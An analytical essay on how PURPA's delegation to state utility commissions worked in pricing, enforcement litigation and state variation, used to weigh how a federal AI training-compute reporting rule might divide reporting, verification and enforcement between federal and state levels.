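# PURPA's delegation to the states and what it suggests for federal AI compute-reporting rules

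## What did PURPA leave to the states, and what would an AI reporting rule ask for?

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), a US federal law, requires electric utilities to buy power from small renewable plants and from cogeneration plants, which produce electricity and useful heat together. Congress capped the price and left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write the general rules and the states to apply them. The state commissions that regulate electric utilities therefore decided much of what a small producer could earn.

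Congress could divide the work similarly if it required the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report how much computing power they use and how they manage safety. Nearly fifty years of experience with PURPA offer some evidence of the problems such a rule might have if states carried it out.

### The electricity business in 1978

In 1978 an American household or factory normally had one electricity supplier. That company owned the power stations, long-distance lines and local wires, and a state commission usually set its prices. The arrangement rested on the view that electricity was a natural monopoly, a business in which one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several. The Congressional Research Service (1998) attributes this view to long-term costs that tended to fall, the large investment needed to enter the market, and technology that limited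 the number of potential entrants. Large central power stations were the main source of the falling costs, according to *The Full Cost of Electricity*, a University of Texas study.

Most independent producers were factories, such as paper mills and oil refineries, that made power for their own use. A mill with electricity to spare could sell it only to the local utility, which could refuse to buy it. FERC described three obstacles for these producers in the preamble to its main PURPA regulations, *Small Power Production and Cogeneration Facilities* (1980), usually known as Order 69. Utilities had no general duty to buy the power at an appropriate price. Some charged independent producers discriminatorily high rates for back-up power, which a factory needs when its own generator breaks down. And a producer that sold to the grid risked state and federal regulation as a utility.

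### Section 210, step by step

Congress addressed all of this in section 210 of PURPA. The text now in force, the U.S. Code's *Cogeneration and small power production*, keeps the original sequence. FERC first writes the rules after consulting federal and state regulators. The rules must require utilities to buy electricity from "qualifying facilities" and sell electricity to them. A qualifying facility is a cogeneration plant, or a renewable plant of up to 80 megawatts (MW), that meets federal criteria. Each state commission then has one year to implement the rules, after public notice and a hearing, for every utility whose prices it sets. Utilities outside state price regulation, such as many city-owned ones, implement the rules themselves. If FERC revises a rule, the one-year period starts again. FERC and the courts can act against a state that does not comply.

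Congress gave only general instructions on price. The price must be just and reasonable for the utility's customers and in the public interest, and it must not discriminate against the producer. FERC may not set it above what the utility would have spent to generate the same power itself or buy it from someone else. FERC calls this amount the "avoided cost".

The statute made avoided cost a ceiling, so FERC could have chosen a lower price, and several utilities asked it to. They proposed to "split the savings", as utilities often did when they traded power with each other. Suppose a mill can generate a megawatt-hour for $30 and the utility would otherwise spend $40. Under a split, the mill would receive $35 and the utility's customers would save $5. FERC rejected the idea and ordered utilities to pay new plants the full avoided cost, which is $40 in this example. It reasoned that the savings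 would be insignificant when spread over all the utility's customers, while the same money could be a real incentive for a small group of producers. Splitting the savings would also have required regulators to investigate each producer's costs, which Congress had wanted to avoid. FERC also rejected paying a fixed percentage of avoided cost, because a producer would then stop generating when its costs exceeded that reduced price, even if its power was still cheaper than the utility's.

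Paying full avoided cost leaves the utility's customers, on paper, exactly as well off as before, with no savings to offset an error in the estimate. If a state commission estimates avoided cost too high, customers pay for the entire error, and if it estimates too low, plants worth building may never be built. FERC gave the states the job of making this estimate.

In 2005 Congress narrowed the duty to buy by letting FERC release utilities from signing new contracts where qualifying facilities have fair access to competitive wholesale markets.

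### What Order 69 fixed and what it left open

Some commenters on the draft regulations doubted that state commissions could implement them adequately and asked FERC to write specific rules that every state would adopt without change. FERC declined, reasoning that experiments by the states were more likely to develop workable principles for a difficult kind of pricing. It gave the states "great latitude" in how they carried out the rules. A commission could issue regulations, settle disputes between producers and utilities one at a time, or do anything else reasonably designed to carry out the federal requirements. It could also apply for a waiver from a requirement that was not necessary to encourage these plants.

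So the states' latitude came partly from FERC. Congress required the states to implement FERC's rules but let FERC decide which rules were necessary, and FERC chose to write fairly general ones.

| Matter | What FERC fixed nationally in 1980 | What the state commission could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to buy | Utilities buy all the power a qualifying facility offers, except in emergencies and some periods of very low demand | How utilities give notice of such periods, and how to check their claims |
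| Price for new plants | Full avoided cost, if construction began on or after 9 November 1978 | The method of calculating avoided cost |
| Price for older plants | Enough to encourage production | Full avoided cost or something lower |
| Standard price lists | Compulsory for plants of up to 100 kilowatts | Whether to offer them to larger plants, and whether to vary them by technology |
| Payment for capacity | Due if the plant lets the utility avoid capacity costs | How to judge and value the plant's contribution |
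| Contracts | A producer may commit itself to deliver over a set term, at a price fixed in advance | The length of the term |
| Connection to the grid | The utility must connect the plant, and the producer pays the reasonable extra cost | Safety standards, and whether the producer may pay over time |

At the time, FERC took the view that a state could use its own law to set a price above the federal one, but not below it. In 1995 FERC reversed its position on higher prices, ruling that PURPA preempted state laws requiring utilities to pay more than avoided cost.

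The method of calculation, the payment for capacity and the length of the contract were the choices in the right-hand column that most affected a producer's income.

**The method.** Avoided cost is a comparison between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can read it off a meter. FERC described one way to estimate it. The utility works out the total cost of meeting future demand under its best long-range plan without the qualifying facility. It then works out the total cost under its best plan with the facility, leaving out any payment to the facility. The avoided cost is the difference:

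avoided cost = (system cost without the facility) − (system cost with the facility, before paying it)

Both terms depend on forecasts of fuel prices, demand, and which power stations the utility would have built. FERC did not require this method, but it ruled out some mistakes. A commission could not use the utility's average cost, because utilities switch off their most expensive generators first, so an outside purchase displaces the most expensive power on the system. It also should not combine the high construction cost of a plant that runs all day with the high fuel cost of one that runs only at peak hours, since no real plant has both and the utility would overpay. Within those limits, FERC accepted any method that reasonably accounted for the utility's avoided costs and still encouraged small producers. It conceded that turning the principle into a number was extremely difficult.

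**Payment for capacity.** Energy costs are the costs of running a power station, mainly fuel, and capacity costs are the costs of having one, mainly the capital spent on building it. Any purchase from a qualifying facility saves the utility some energy costs, but it saves capacity costs only if the utility can rely on the facility enough to postpone a new power station, build a smaller one, or buy less firm power from a neighbouring utility.

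Whether a plant meets that test is partly a matter of judgement. FERC thought a plant burning municipal waste might well qualify, since it could schedule repairs for times of low demand. A single wind turbine that turned only in a strong wind might earn nothing for capacity, but many turbines spread over a wide area could together provide some dependable capacity, and FERC wanted commissions to count it. Solar cells deserved some credit where demand peaked on summer afternoons. The utility's position also mattered, because a company with more power stations than it needed had no immediate capacity cost to avoid.

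**The length of the contract.** Investors in a new plant want to know the price before they build, so FERC let the producer choose between a price calculated at the time of delivery and one calculated when it made the commitment. FERC recognised that a price fixed in advance would sometimes be higher or lower than the utility's real avoided cost, but it expected the errors to balance out in the long run. It set no minimum term, so a contract of either two or twenty years could satisfy the wording.

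### A worked example

A hypothetical 20 MW plant that runs for half of the 8,760 hours in a year produces 20 × 8,760 × 0.5 = 87,600 MWh.

State A credits only energy, at $40 per MWh, and the plant earns $3.5 million a year. State B credits the same $40 for energy and adds $20 per MWh for capacity, so an identical plant there earns $5.3 million a year, 50% more, under the same federal law.

Contract length multiplies the difference. If State B offers twenty-year contracts, the owner can show a bank about $105 million of contracted revenue. If it offers five-year contracts at the same price, the owner can show only about $26 million, and a bank that expects repayment over fifteen years may well refuse the loan. A longer contract can therefore be worth more to a developer even if its price is lower.

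State A may still be following the rules. If its utility already has spare power stations, the new plant saves only fuel, and the correct payment for capacity is zero. If the utility is about to build a power station that the plant could help it postpone, zero is too low. An investigator would have to look at the utility's plans as well as the prices to tell which is true, so judging PURPA's record takes more than ranking states by price.

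States are still largely responsible for calculating avoided costs and setting contract terms, according to *Three Trends in State PURPA Implementation* by DSIRE Insight, a research service at North Carolina State University. FERC expanded their role in Order 872, published as *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020), which allowed states to require that the energy price vary over the life of a contract while the capacity price stays fixed. In 1980, producers could choose a fixed energy price.

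### The duty to consider

Section 210 was one of two ways Congress involved the states. The other was Title I of the *Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978*, which concerns the prices utilities charge their own customers. Congress asked much less of the states there, requiring state commissions only to consider each standard on a federal list. The original six covered matters such as time-of-day rates, under which electricity costs more at busy hours, and declining block rates, under which the unit price falls as a customer uses more. Congress wanted utilities to drop declining block rates unless their costs fell in the same way. Title I applied only to utilities with retail sales above 500 million kilowatt-hours a year.

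A commission must give public notice, hold a hearing, and publish a written decision based on the evidence. It may then decide that the standard is unsuitable. It may also decline to adopt a standard it finds suitable, provided that it states its reasons in writing. Under this duty to consider, the federal government sets the agenda and the procedure, but the state makes the decision. The Supreme Court upheld both Title I and section 210 in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Mississippi* (1982), summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter.

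The two forms of delegation call for different tests of success. A state that held its Title I hearings and rejected every standard did all that Congress required, so we should expect a patchwork of adoptions and refusals. Under section 210, a state could not refuse, and although it could choose among methods, each had to lead to full avoided cost.

### What an AI reporting rule would ask for

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Regulators are interested in it because, before anyone has tested the finished model, it gives a rough sign of how capable the model may be.

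A **frontier developer** is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above a compute threshold set in law, usually 10^26 operations. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform that many, and 50,000 such chips working together would need about two months. Few companies can afford this, so a rule with that threshold would cover far fewer firms than PURPA, which covers utilities and small producers.

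A **safety framework** is a document in which a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what it will do if it finds them, and who in the company decides. An **incident report** is a notice the developer sends to a public authority, normally within a fixed time, after a critical safety incident such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model.

These terms all describe what a developer must disclose. Two other duties are easy to confuse with disclosure, and a law could assign each to a different level of government.

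- **Reporting** means that the developer hands over a figure or a document.
- **Verification** means that someone else checks whether it is true and complete.
- **Enforcement** means that a public authority or a court acts against a developer that reports falsely, late or not at all.

Suppose a developer reports that it used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, just under the threshold. An auditor verifies the report by comparing it with the data centre's records. If the true figure is 1.2 × 10^26, the developer should have met the duties of a frontier developer, and fining it for failing to do so is enforcement. A state office needs only a few clerks and secure storage to receive reports, but it needs engineers and legal access to company records to verify them.

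PURPA had its own reporting requirement, and FERC gave the states only part of the responsibility for administering it. Under Order 69, the larger utilities had to disclose, at least every two years, their estimated avoided energy costs for the current year and the next five, and their plans for new power stations over ten years. FERC imposed this duty directly on the utilities and backed it with federal penalties. A state commission could ask for different data if avoided costs could still be derived from them, but it had to notify FERC within 30 days. FERC left verification to the states. After commenters objected that the draft provided no way to validate the utilities' figures, FERC made the data subject to review by the state commission and required the utility to justify them.

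Under PURPA, states had the most discretion after that review, when a commission used the data to set a price. An AI reporting rule would have no equivalent step, because no payment would depend on the reported number. States could still differ over how to count operations, how much detail a safety framework needs, and which events are serious enough to report. These questions are narrower than what electricity from an unbuilt power station would be worth, though some also require judgement.

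As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a rule that leaves AI reporting, verification or enforcement to the states, so the comparison with PURPA is about a possible design. Under a rule modelled on section 210, a federal agency would define training compute and the contents of a report, and each state would collect and check the reports. Under a rule modelled on Title I, each state would only have to hold a hearing on a federal reporting standard and could then decline to adopt it.

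## Who could make a state carry out PURPA?

PURPA required state commissions to implement FERC's rules, but a producer that thought its state had failed to do so usually had to prove it in court, at its own expense. FERC could also sue a state commission. It did so once in PURPA's first 35 years, against Idaho in March 2013, and dropped the case nine months later.

### From the state commission to federal court

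If a utility refuses to sign a contract with the developer of a 10 MW wind farm, the developer still has the right to commit itself to sell power for a set term, which obliges the utility to buy it. FERC calls this duty a **legally enforceable obligation** and introduced it to stop utilities from escaping PURPA by refusing to sign contracts. The date the obligation arises can determine what a project earns, because it can fix the avoided cost that the developer is paid. FERC let the states decide what a developer must do to create such an obligation, and much of the later litigation concerned those decisions.

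A developer would normally start by complaining to the state commission, which can order the utility to buy. Afton Energy, which was developing a wood-waste cogeneration plant, accused Idaho Power of dragging out negotiations, and Idaho's commission ordered the utility to buy the plant's output at a fixed price for 35 years. Idaho Power objected that the region already had too much generating capacity and that state law gave the commission no power to impose such a contract. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld the order in January 1984, according to the energy bar's *Report of the Committee on Cogeneration and Small Power Production Facilities* (1984).

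If the commission sides with the utility, the developer can go to state court under section 210(g). This subsection lets courts review the commission's proceedings and lets any person sue a utility or a producer to enforce the state's own PURPA requirements. In *Portland General Electric Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called state adjudication the "mainstay" of PURPA enforcement.

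Section 210(h) also lets a utility or a qualifying facility petition FERC to enforce a state's duty to implement FERC's rules. FERC can then sue the state commission in federal district court. If FERC has not sued within 60 days, the petitioner can sue the commission. Nobody else can use this procedure. In 2016 FERC dismissed a complaint against Montana's commission from two advocacy groups, Vote Solar and the Montana Environmental Information Center, partly because they were neither utilities nor qualifying facilities. In January 2017 FERC added that it had sole discretion over whether to enforce PURPA and that courts could not review its decision, according to the law-firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report.

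FERC has a more direct role for renewable plants between 30 and 80 MW because it regulates their wholesale sales under a separate law, the Federal Power Act. FERC and the federal courts are responsible for enforcement in disputes over those sales.

### FERC's advisory orders

FERC often answers a petition with a "notice of intent not to act", which means that FERC will not sue. It may attach a declaratory order giving its view on whether the state broke the rules, but the order is not binding.

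The owners of PáTu, a six-turbine wind farm in Oregon, argued for years with Portland General Electric over how much of the farm's power the utility had to buy. The utility made PáTu promise a day ahead how many whole megawatts it would deliver in each hour. If the farm promised 3 MW and produced 4.8, the utility paid for 3, and PáTu had to sell the rest elsewhere for less. Oregon's commission ruled in 2014 that the utility must buy all the power PáTu delivered, but it appeared to let the utility refuse power above the promised amount. A state appeals court affirmed that decision without explanation. PáTu then complained to FERC, which concluded in January 2015 that the utility had to take the farm's entire output.

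The D.C. Circuit dismissed Portland General Electric's challenge to FERC's order because there was nothing to review. FERC had written that the utility "must" take the power, but it had set no deadline or penalty, and its own lawyers told the court that the order was only advice. The judges wrote that they were "mystified" by FERC's habit of using mandatory language in such orders.

Some commissions follow FERC's advice anyway. In January 2014 the Oregon Public Utility Commission (2014) withdrew one of its orders after FERC disagreed with it, and told Idaho Power to sign a contract with a small plant owned by Kootenai Electric Cooperative. In 2017 Montana's commission instead kept a rule that FERC had found unlawful, and described FERC's order as "advisory only".

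### Challenging a rule or challenging a decision

Where a producer can take a complaint depends on what it says the state did wrong. In an **implementation** challenge, the producer argues that the state has failed to put FERC's rules into effect or has adopted a rule that conflicts with them. This kind of challenge can go to FERC and then to federal court. In an **as-applied** challenge, which belongs in state court, the producer accepts the state's rule but argues that the commission or the utility misapplied it in one case.

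For example, a state might require a developer to sign a grid connection agreement before the utility has any obligation to it. The developer is challenging implementation if it argues that FERC's rules forbid this requirement, and challenging an application if it argues that the state commission overlooked its signed agreement.

FERC gave its own version of this division in a policy statement of 31 May 1983, which the *Report of the Committee on Cogeneration and Small Power Production Facilities* quotes at length. FERC would generally only check that a state's plan for carrying out PURPA was consistent with the Act and the federal regulations. After that, state courts would ensure that utilities and producers dealt with each other in good faith and followed the local rules. FERC claimed authority over states that adopted conflicting regulations or failed to hold the required hearings, but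 even in those cases it expected most proceedings to begin at state level.

Under this division, most disputes go to state courts because most involve a single utility, project and contract. Whether negotiations had gone far enough to create an obligation, or whether the utility stalled, depends on what happened in emails and meetings, and the state commission has usually already made findings about that.

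The distinction between implementation and as-applied challenges is also hard to apply, because FERC allowed states to carry out PURPA by settling disputes one at a time. A commission that does this may announce a general rule in the same order that rejects a particular contract. In their 2013 lawsuit, FERC called its claim an implementation challenge, while Idaho's commission called it an as-applied challenge that came too late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho left the question open in a preliminary ruling in December 2013, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Idaho Public Utilities Commission*.

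A developer that chooses the wrong forum can lose its case. Idaho allowed 42 days to appeal a commission order, and one wind developer, Rainbow, missed that deadline before it turned to FERC. A federal trial court in New Mexico later read the federal route so narrowly that it would cover little beyond a state's outright failure to implement a FERC rule. The law firm Steptoe, commenting before any appeal in that case, advised producers to file in state and federal court at the same time, which would require small developers to pay for two lawsuits.

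### What FERC did with its power to sue

The first enforcement petition FERC received was against the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, a utility outside state price regulation. FERC refused it and announced it would almost always refer producers to the states or the local courts, according to the trade-journal article *FERC turns down first bid for enforcement under PURPA*. After the petition, the utility began to recognise qualifying facilities, but it then proposed to charge them twice the normal demand charge for back-up power.

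FERC's only suit against a state commission arose from a surge of wind projects in Idaho. The state offered a standard price to wind farms that averaged up to 10 megawatts over a month. In November 2010, utilities complained that developers were splitting large wind farms into smaller ones to qualify, and asked the state commission to cut the limit to 100 kilowatts. On 3 December the state commission announced that any change would apply from 14 December, and in February 2011 it lowered the limit to 100 kilowatts for wind and solar plants.

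Several developers had been negotiating contracts for months and missed the cut-off by days. The developer of the two Grouse Creek wind farms settled its last disagreements with Idaho Power on 19 November 2010, but it signed on 21 December and the utility signed a week later. The commission rejected the contracts because they took effect after the cut-off.

FERC sided with the developers. It reasoned that a legally enforceable obligation could exist before anyone signed a contract, so the signing date could not settle the matter. The law firm Van Ness Feldman (2014) counted four orders between 2011 and 2013 in which FERC found that Idaho had wrongly rejected a total of 12 contracts.

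The first of these orders had some effect. After FERC supported a developer named Cedar Creek in October 2011, the Idaho commission reopened the case and approved a settlement that gave the developer the old price. In March 2012 the commission told FERC that it did not dispute FERC's reading of the regulation. But that September it rejected the Grouse Creek contracts again, for a different reason. It now held that a developer without a signed contract must show that the utility's conduct had prevented one, and it found that Idaho Power had not delayed the negotiations.

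FERC granted Grouse Creek's petition on 15 March 2013 and sued the state commission a week later. In Power Magazine's *PURPA at 35* (2013), the energy lawyer Glenn Benson wrote that the industry had regarded such a suit as a "nuclear option". Producers in Minnesota, Vermont, Montana and Texas soon filed their own petitions.

The Idaho Supreme Court ruled first, in *Idaho Power Company v. Idaho Public Utilities Commission* (18 December 2013), and upheld the commission's rejection of the Grouse Creek contracts. It held that FERC had left each state to decide when an obligation arises, and that FERC's declaratory orders were only statements of its position. One justice agreed with the result but criticised the commission's reasoning. He pointed out that the contracts were to take effect only if the commission approved them, so it could not reject them and then use their terms against the developer.

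FERC settled six days later. Under FERC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2013), the Idaho commission acknowledged that a legally enforceable obligation can arise before the parties put a contract in writing, and FERC withdrew its complaint. The agreement did not revive any of the rejected contracts. A commentary on the legal site JD Supra, *FERC Performs an About Face in Idaho*, called the acknowledgement of "questionable value". That seems fair, since the commission had accepted the same point in March 2012. The settlement did not change Idaho's rule on what a developer had to prove, which was the issue still in dispute.

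The commission had a serious argument about price. Grouse Creek's lawyers conceded in the Idaho Supreme Court that they would not have appealed if they had expected an individual calculation to match the standard price. If they were right to expect a lower price, the old contracts would have made Idaho Power's customers pay more than avoided cost, which PURPA does not require. FERC had a strong case on when an obligation can arise, but winning it might have raised the price above that federal ceiling.

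After the Idaho case, FERC went back to declining petitions. It issued notices of intent not to act in disputes over Montana's rules in December 2016, New Mexico's in February 2019 and California's in October 2022. According to Troutman Energy Report, the group in the California case, CAlifornians for Renewable Energy, needed FERC's refusal before it could add new claims to a federal lawsuit dating from 2011.

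### Private suits that changed a state's rules

Winding Creek Solar sued California's commissioners in 2013 over the Renewable Market Adjusting Tariff (Re-MAT), a programme that offered standard contracts to plants of up to 3 MW, first come, first served. The price moved up or down every two months depending on how many developers were willing to sell at the current price. California also capped the total power that utilities had to buy under the programme.

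The company won in the trial court in December 2017 and in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in July 2019. The appeals court found two violations (Justia, *Winding Creek Solar, LLC v. Peterman*, 2019). California had capped the amount of power utilities had to buy from qualifying facilities, although PURPA makes them buy all that is offered. It had also let the price depend on developers' willingness to sell, which did not measure what the utility would otherwise have spent.

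California also had a standard contract outside Re-MAT, but its only price formula relied on figures that nobody could know when the parties signed. FERC had concluded that this contract met its rules. In a case brought by a private company, the judges disagreed and refused to defer to FERC's "unreasoned conclusion", according to Steptoe's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Winding Creek Formula Rates Do Not Satisfy Price Set*.

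Winding Creek still did not get a contract. It had asked the court for one with Pacific Gas and Electric at a specified price, but the utility was not a party to the case, and the judges would not order it to buy under a modified version of a programme they had just struck down. Part of the problem is that section 210(h) lets a producer sue the state commission, but the contract has to come from the utility.

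Solar developers in Montana had a similar experience, described in *Bear Gulch Solar, LLC v. Montana Public Service Commission* (Kolberg 2020). Their parent company, FLS Energy, had invested about $750,000 in their projects while the standard price averaged $66 per megawatt-hour. In May 2016 the utility, NorthWestern Energy, asked the state commission to cut the price to $31. By 16 June the developers had signed contracts at the old price and sent them to NorthWestern, but the commission let projects keep that price only if they also had a signed agreement for connecting to the grid, and none of theirs did.

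FERC found that requirement unlawful in December 2016 but declined to sue the state commission, which kept the requirement in place. The developers went to federal court in January 2018, and in March the commission began to rewrite its rule. The trial judge thought the lawsuit was at least part of the reason. The new rule, finished in June, applied only to future projects. The judge declared the old rule unlawful but held that he had no jurisdiction to order contracts at $66, because that was an as-applied claim. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit set aside his declaration too, because the state had already replaced the rule and the dispute was over.

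### A suit that failed in Texas

Texas allowed only producers of "firm" power, meaning power available on a guaranteed schedule, to create a legally enforceable obligation. Wind farms could rarely qualify, so they had to sell at the utility's avoided cost at the time of delivery. Exelon, which owned a wind farm in the state, tried to hold the local utility, Southwestern Public Service, to a long-term obligation. The utility replied that Exelon wanted a price well above what its power would sell for on the spot market.

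FERC declined to sue Texas in 2009 but declared that the firm-power rule conflicted with FERC's regulations. Exelon then sued the Texas commissioners and won in the federal trial court. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed the decision in *Exelon Wind 1, LLC v. Nelson*. *Decentralization and Deference* (Raker 2017) examines the case in detail.

The majority relied on the court's 2005 decision in another Texas case, which let the state deny an obligation to any plant that could not deliver within 90 days. It read that decision to mean that states, not FERC, decide when an obligation arises. It also relied on the structure of FERC's regulation, which lets producers either sell power as it becomes available or commit to a term. The judges reasoned that if every producer could choose to commit, nobody would choose the other option and FERC would have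 had no reason to offer it.

Raker answers that a producer might well prefer not to bind itself, for example if it expects market prices to rise. He also notes that the regulation gives the choice to "each" qualifying facility. His reading seems better, because the Texas rule did more than define when an obligation begins. In practice, it took the option away from nearly all producers using a technology that PURPA was meant to encourage.

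The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about why Congress involved the states. If Congress wanted them to experiment, a court has some reason to respect a state's reading even when FERC objects. Raker thinks Congress used the states mainly because one federal agency could not easily administer a complicated scheme alone. If so, the states are carrying out a national policy, and FERC's reading of its own regulation should prevail over theirs. Order 69 gives each side some support. In it, FERC welcomed experiments in pricing but also gave producers the right to choose between the two ways of selling.

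### Neglect, or the enforcement Congress chose?

Kolberg sees these cases as a failure of oversight. She argues that the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Montana case lets commissions frustrate PURPA "with impunity", because a state can enforce an unlawful rule for as long as it is useful and replace it once a developer sues. She also writes, wrongly, that FERC had never brought an enforcement action. The Idaho suit was one, but it does little to weaken her argument. Texas won in court five years after FERC found its rule unlawful, and Montana did not begin to change its rule until 15 months after FERC objected.

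FERC's restraint can also be read as part of Congress's plan. The statute says that FERC "may" enforce the states' duty, gives producers their own right to sue if FERC does not act within 60 days, and directs claims against utilities to state courts. On this reading, a notice of intent not to act is how a producer gets into federal court. The Supreme Court had accepted in *FERC v. Mississippi* that state tribunals could enforce the federal rights PURPA created. Benson, writing in Power Magazine in 2013, thought the arrangement had worked well because states had generally kept within their limits.

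State courts enforced those limits in some early cases, and not only in producers' favor. In February 1984 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down prices that the state commission had openly set above avoided cost. The commission had included a payment for capacity even though it acknowledged that Kansas utilities had more power stations than they needed.

The statute's wording suggests that Congress meant private parties and state courts to do most of the enforcing, but later cases give reason to doubt that they could do it well. The Fifth Circuit and the Idaho Supreme Court both largely left the meaning of a federal right to the state accused of denying it. The suits that did change state rules helped future developers more than the companies that paid for them. Winding Creek spent six years in court and did not get a contract, and the Montana developers lost the price they had based their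 investment on. A developer that expects the same result has little reason to sue, even when its legal argument is good.

These lawsuits cannot show how common the problem was, because developers that accepted worse contracts or abandoned their projects produced no judgments, and neither did states that followed the rules without being sued. They do show that enforcement was weakest where FERC's regulations left a gap. When Kansas departed from a clear federal limit on price, its own supreme court corrected it. Idaho and Texas had filled a gap in the regulations, and courts let their approaches stand. The Fifth Circuit remarked in 2005 that FERC could have written more specific guidelines on legally enforceable obligations if it had thought them necessary. A more precise rule would have given producers a stronger case in any court, whether or not FERC was willing to sue.

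## How differently did the states carry out PURPA, and with what effect?

State commissions used the latitude FERC gave them in very different ways. In 1983 California told its utilities to offer qualifying facilities a long-term contract with prices fixed in advance. At the end of 1985, Connecticut's regulators knew of only one operating plant in the state with a long-term contract they had approved. Although both states applied the same federal rules, California soon had more power under contract than it wanted, and Connecticut had less than it wanted.

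### California's open offer

The state commission approved the California contract, known as Interim Standard Offer 4, on 7 September 1983, according to the legislature's findings in section 2821.5 of the California Public Utilities Code. Earlier contracts had fixed a long-term price for capacity but let the energy price follow short-term costs. The new one also let a producer fix its energy price, usually for ten years.

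A contract from PG&E (1985), the main utility in northern California, shows how the choice worked. The utility offered a "levelised" energy price, one constant price in place of a series of forecast yearly prices. The producer could take 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its energy payment at that price and received the utility's short-run avoided cost for the rest. A cogeneration plant that burned oil or gas could choose only 0 or 20%.

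Suppose the levelised price was $70 per megawatt-hour and fuel prices then fell until the utility could generate for $30. A wind farm that had chosen 100% would still receive $70. A gas-fired plant that had chosen 20% would receive 0.2 × $70 + 0.8 × $30 = $38. The limit was sensible because cheaper gas would also have cut the gas plant's own costs, while the wind farm would still have had the same loan to repay.

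The commission also removed contract terms that made lenders nervous. It rejected a clause, proposed by Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas and Electric, that would have made every signed contract subject to any changes a regulator later ordered (Russo 2001, *Institutions, Exchange Relations, and the Emergence of New Fields*).

Far more developers responded than the state had expected. In 1984 the commission stopped offering the contract to cogeneration plants above 50 MW, but many other developers kept signing it. On 17 April 1985 the commission suspended the offer completely because it had concluded that utilities had contracted for too much capacity and that the prices were too high.

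Oil prices did not collapse until early 1986, so the collapse cannot explain the suspension, although it made the contracts look much worse afterwards. Even with a perfect fuel forecast, California would have had a problem, because it had set a price without limiting how much power utilities had to buy at that price. Suppose a utility needs 1,000 MW of new capacity, and 3,000 MW of small plants accept a standard price of $40 per megawatt-hour for energy plus $20 for capacity. The first 1,000 MW save the utility from building a power station. The other 2,000 MW save only fuel, but the utility pays for their capacity too. If those plants run half the time, customers overpay by 2,000 × 8,760 × 0.5 × $20, or about $175 million a year.

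In July 1985 the commission adopted a method that dealt with this. Plants that let a utility cancel or postpone a power station would receive that station's capital and operating costs, while other plants would receive only the utility's short-run marginal cost. The utility would calculate marginal cost much as FERC had suggested in 1980, by comparing its system costs with and without the small plants, according to the energy bar's *Report of the Committee on Cogeneration and Small Power Production Facilities* for 1985.

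The earliest producers gained little from this. Those with contracts from before September 1983 could not switch to Standard Offer 4 until their old contracts ended, and by then the commission had withdrawn it. Some complained to the legislature that they had to close working plants while holders of the newer contract were building new ones.

California's renewable capacity not owned by utilities grew from 187 MW in 1980 to 3,777 MW in 1996, according to *Incentives, Mandates, and Government* (2001), a study by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. Both figures exclude cogeneration, and the 1996 figure also excludes small hydropower. Wind capacity grew especially fast, from 176 MW in 1982 to 1,015 MW in 1985. But until 1983 state and federal tax credits together covered nearly half the cost of a California wind plant, and the federal credits continued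 until the end of 1985. The EIA thought it virtually impossible to measure the effect of any one incentive when so many operated at once.

### New York's six-cent minimum

In 1980, New York's legislature itself required utilities to pay small producers at least 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, even where avoided cost was lower. Section 66-c of the New York Public Service Law also provides for long-term contracts with plants of up to 80 MW.

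Consolidated Edison, the New York City utility, argued that the 6-cent minimum conflicted with PURPA. An intermediate state court agreed, to the extent that it exceeded the company's avoided cost. New York's highest court reversed that ruling in 1984, relying on FERC's original view that states could set higher prices. In March 1985 the US Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal by six votes to two. The two dissenters pointed out that the Kansas Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion. Until FERC changed its position in 1995, a price above avoided cost could be unlawful in Kansas but required in New York.

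Mount explains in *Paying for Reliability in Deregulated Markets* that New York's legislators had expected 6 cents to become a bargain for utilities as oil prices rose and expensive nuclear stations opened. Instead, fuel prices fell, gas turbines improved and the state had a surplus of power. Utilities ended up with contracts for thousands of megawatts at above-market prices. From 1987, the state required a producer to keep accepting 6 cents until its customers had recovered the early subsidy. That would have worked only if market prices had risen well above 6 cents, and forecasts indicated that they never would.

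The state repealed the minimum for new contracts in 1992, but many existing contracts kept it. New York State Electric and Gas estimated that its contracts with two producers, Lockport and Saranac, would cost customers $2 billion more than the alternatives over their remaining terms. The company wanted lower prices, so it had an interest in a high estimate. The state commission took up the company's case and asked FERC to examine the contracts, but FERC sided with the producers, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *FERC Vindicates New York IPP Contracts*. During the 1990s, regulators let utilities pay producers to give up their contracts and treated the cost as a one-off loss.

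California's price was at least an estimate of avoided cost, while New York's minimum applied regardless of avoided cost. In both states, contracts signed within a few years of each other tended to rest on the same fuel forecast, so when fuel became cheap, nearly all of them were priced too high. FERC had expected errors in long-term prices to balance out, which would be reasonable if the errors were independent.

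### Texas and Connecticut

Texas was one of the two leading states for non-utility power generation, but PURPA was only part of the reason. Oil refineries and petrochemical plants there need large amounts of steam, and many had installed cogeneration equipment before 1978. Michael Dodman, writing in the magazine Resources in the late 1980s, noted that much of the state's capacity existed before Congress passed the Act. In 1985, non-utility producers generated 4 to 10% of the electricity in Texas, California and New England, and from less than 1% to 3% in the rest of the country.

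Sales to utilities are a better sign of PURPA's effect than total output, because a refinery could generate power for itself with or without PURPA. In 1985, utilities nationwide bought about 27,000 of the 95,000 gigawatt-hours that other producers generated. Some of that power could have come from plants older than the Act, since PURPA also gave existing factories a right to sell their spare power. At the end of 1998, biomass plants, some of them older than the Act, made up two thirds of the country's 12,658 MW of renewable qualifying capacity.

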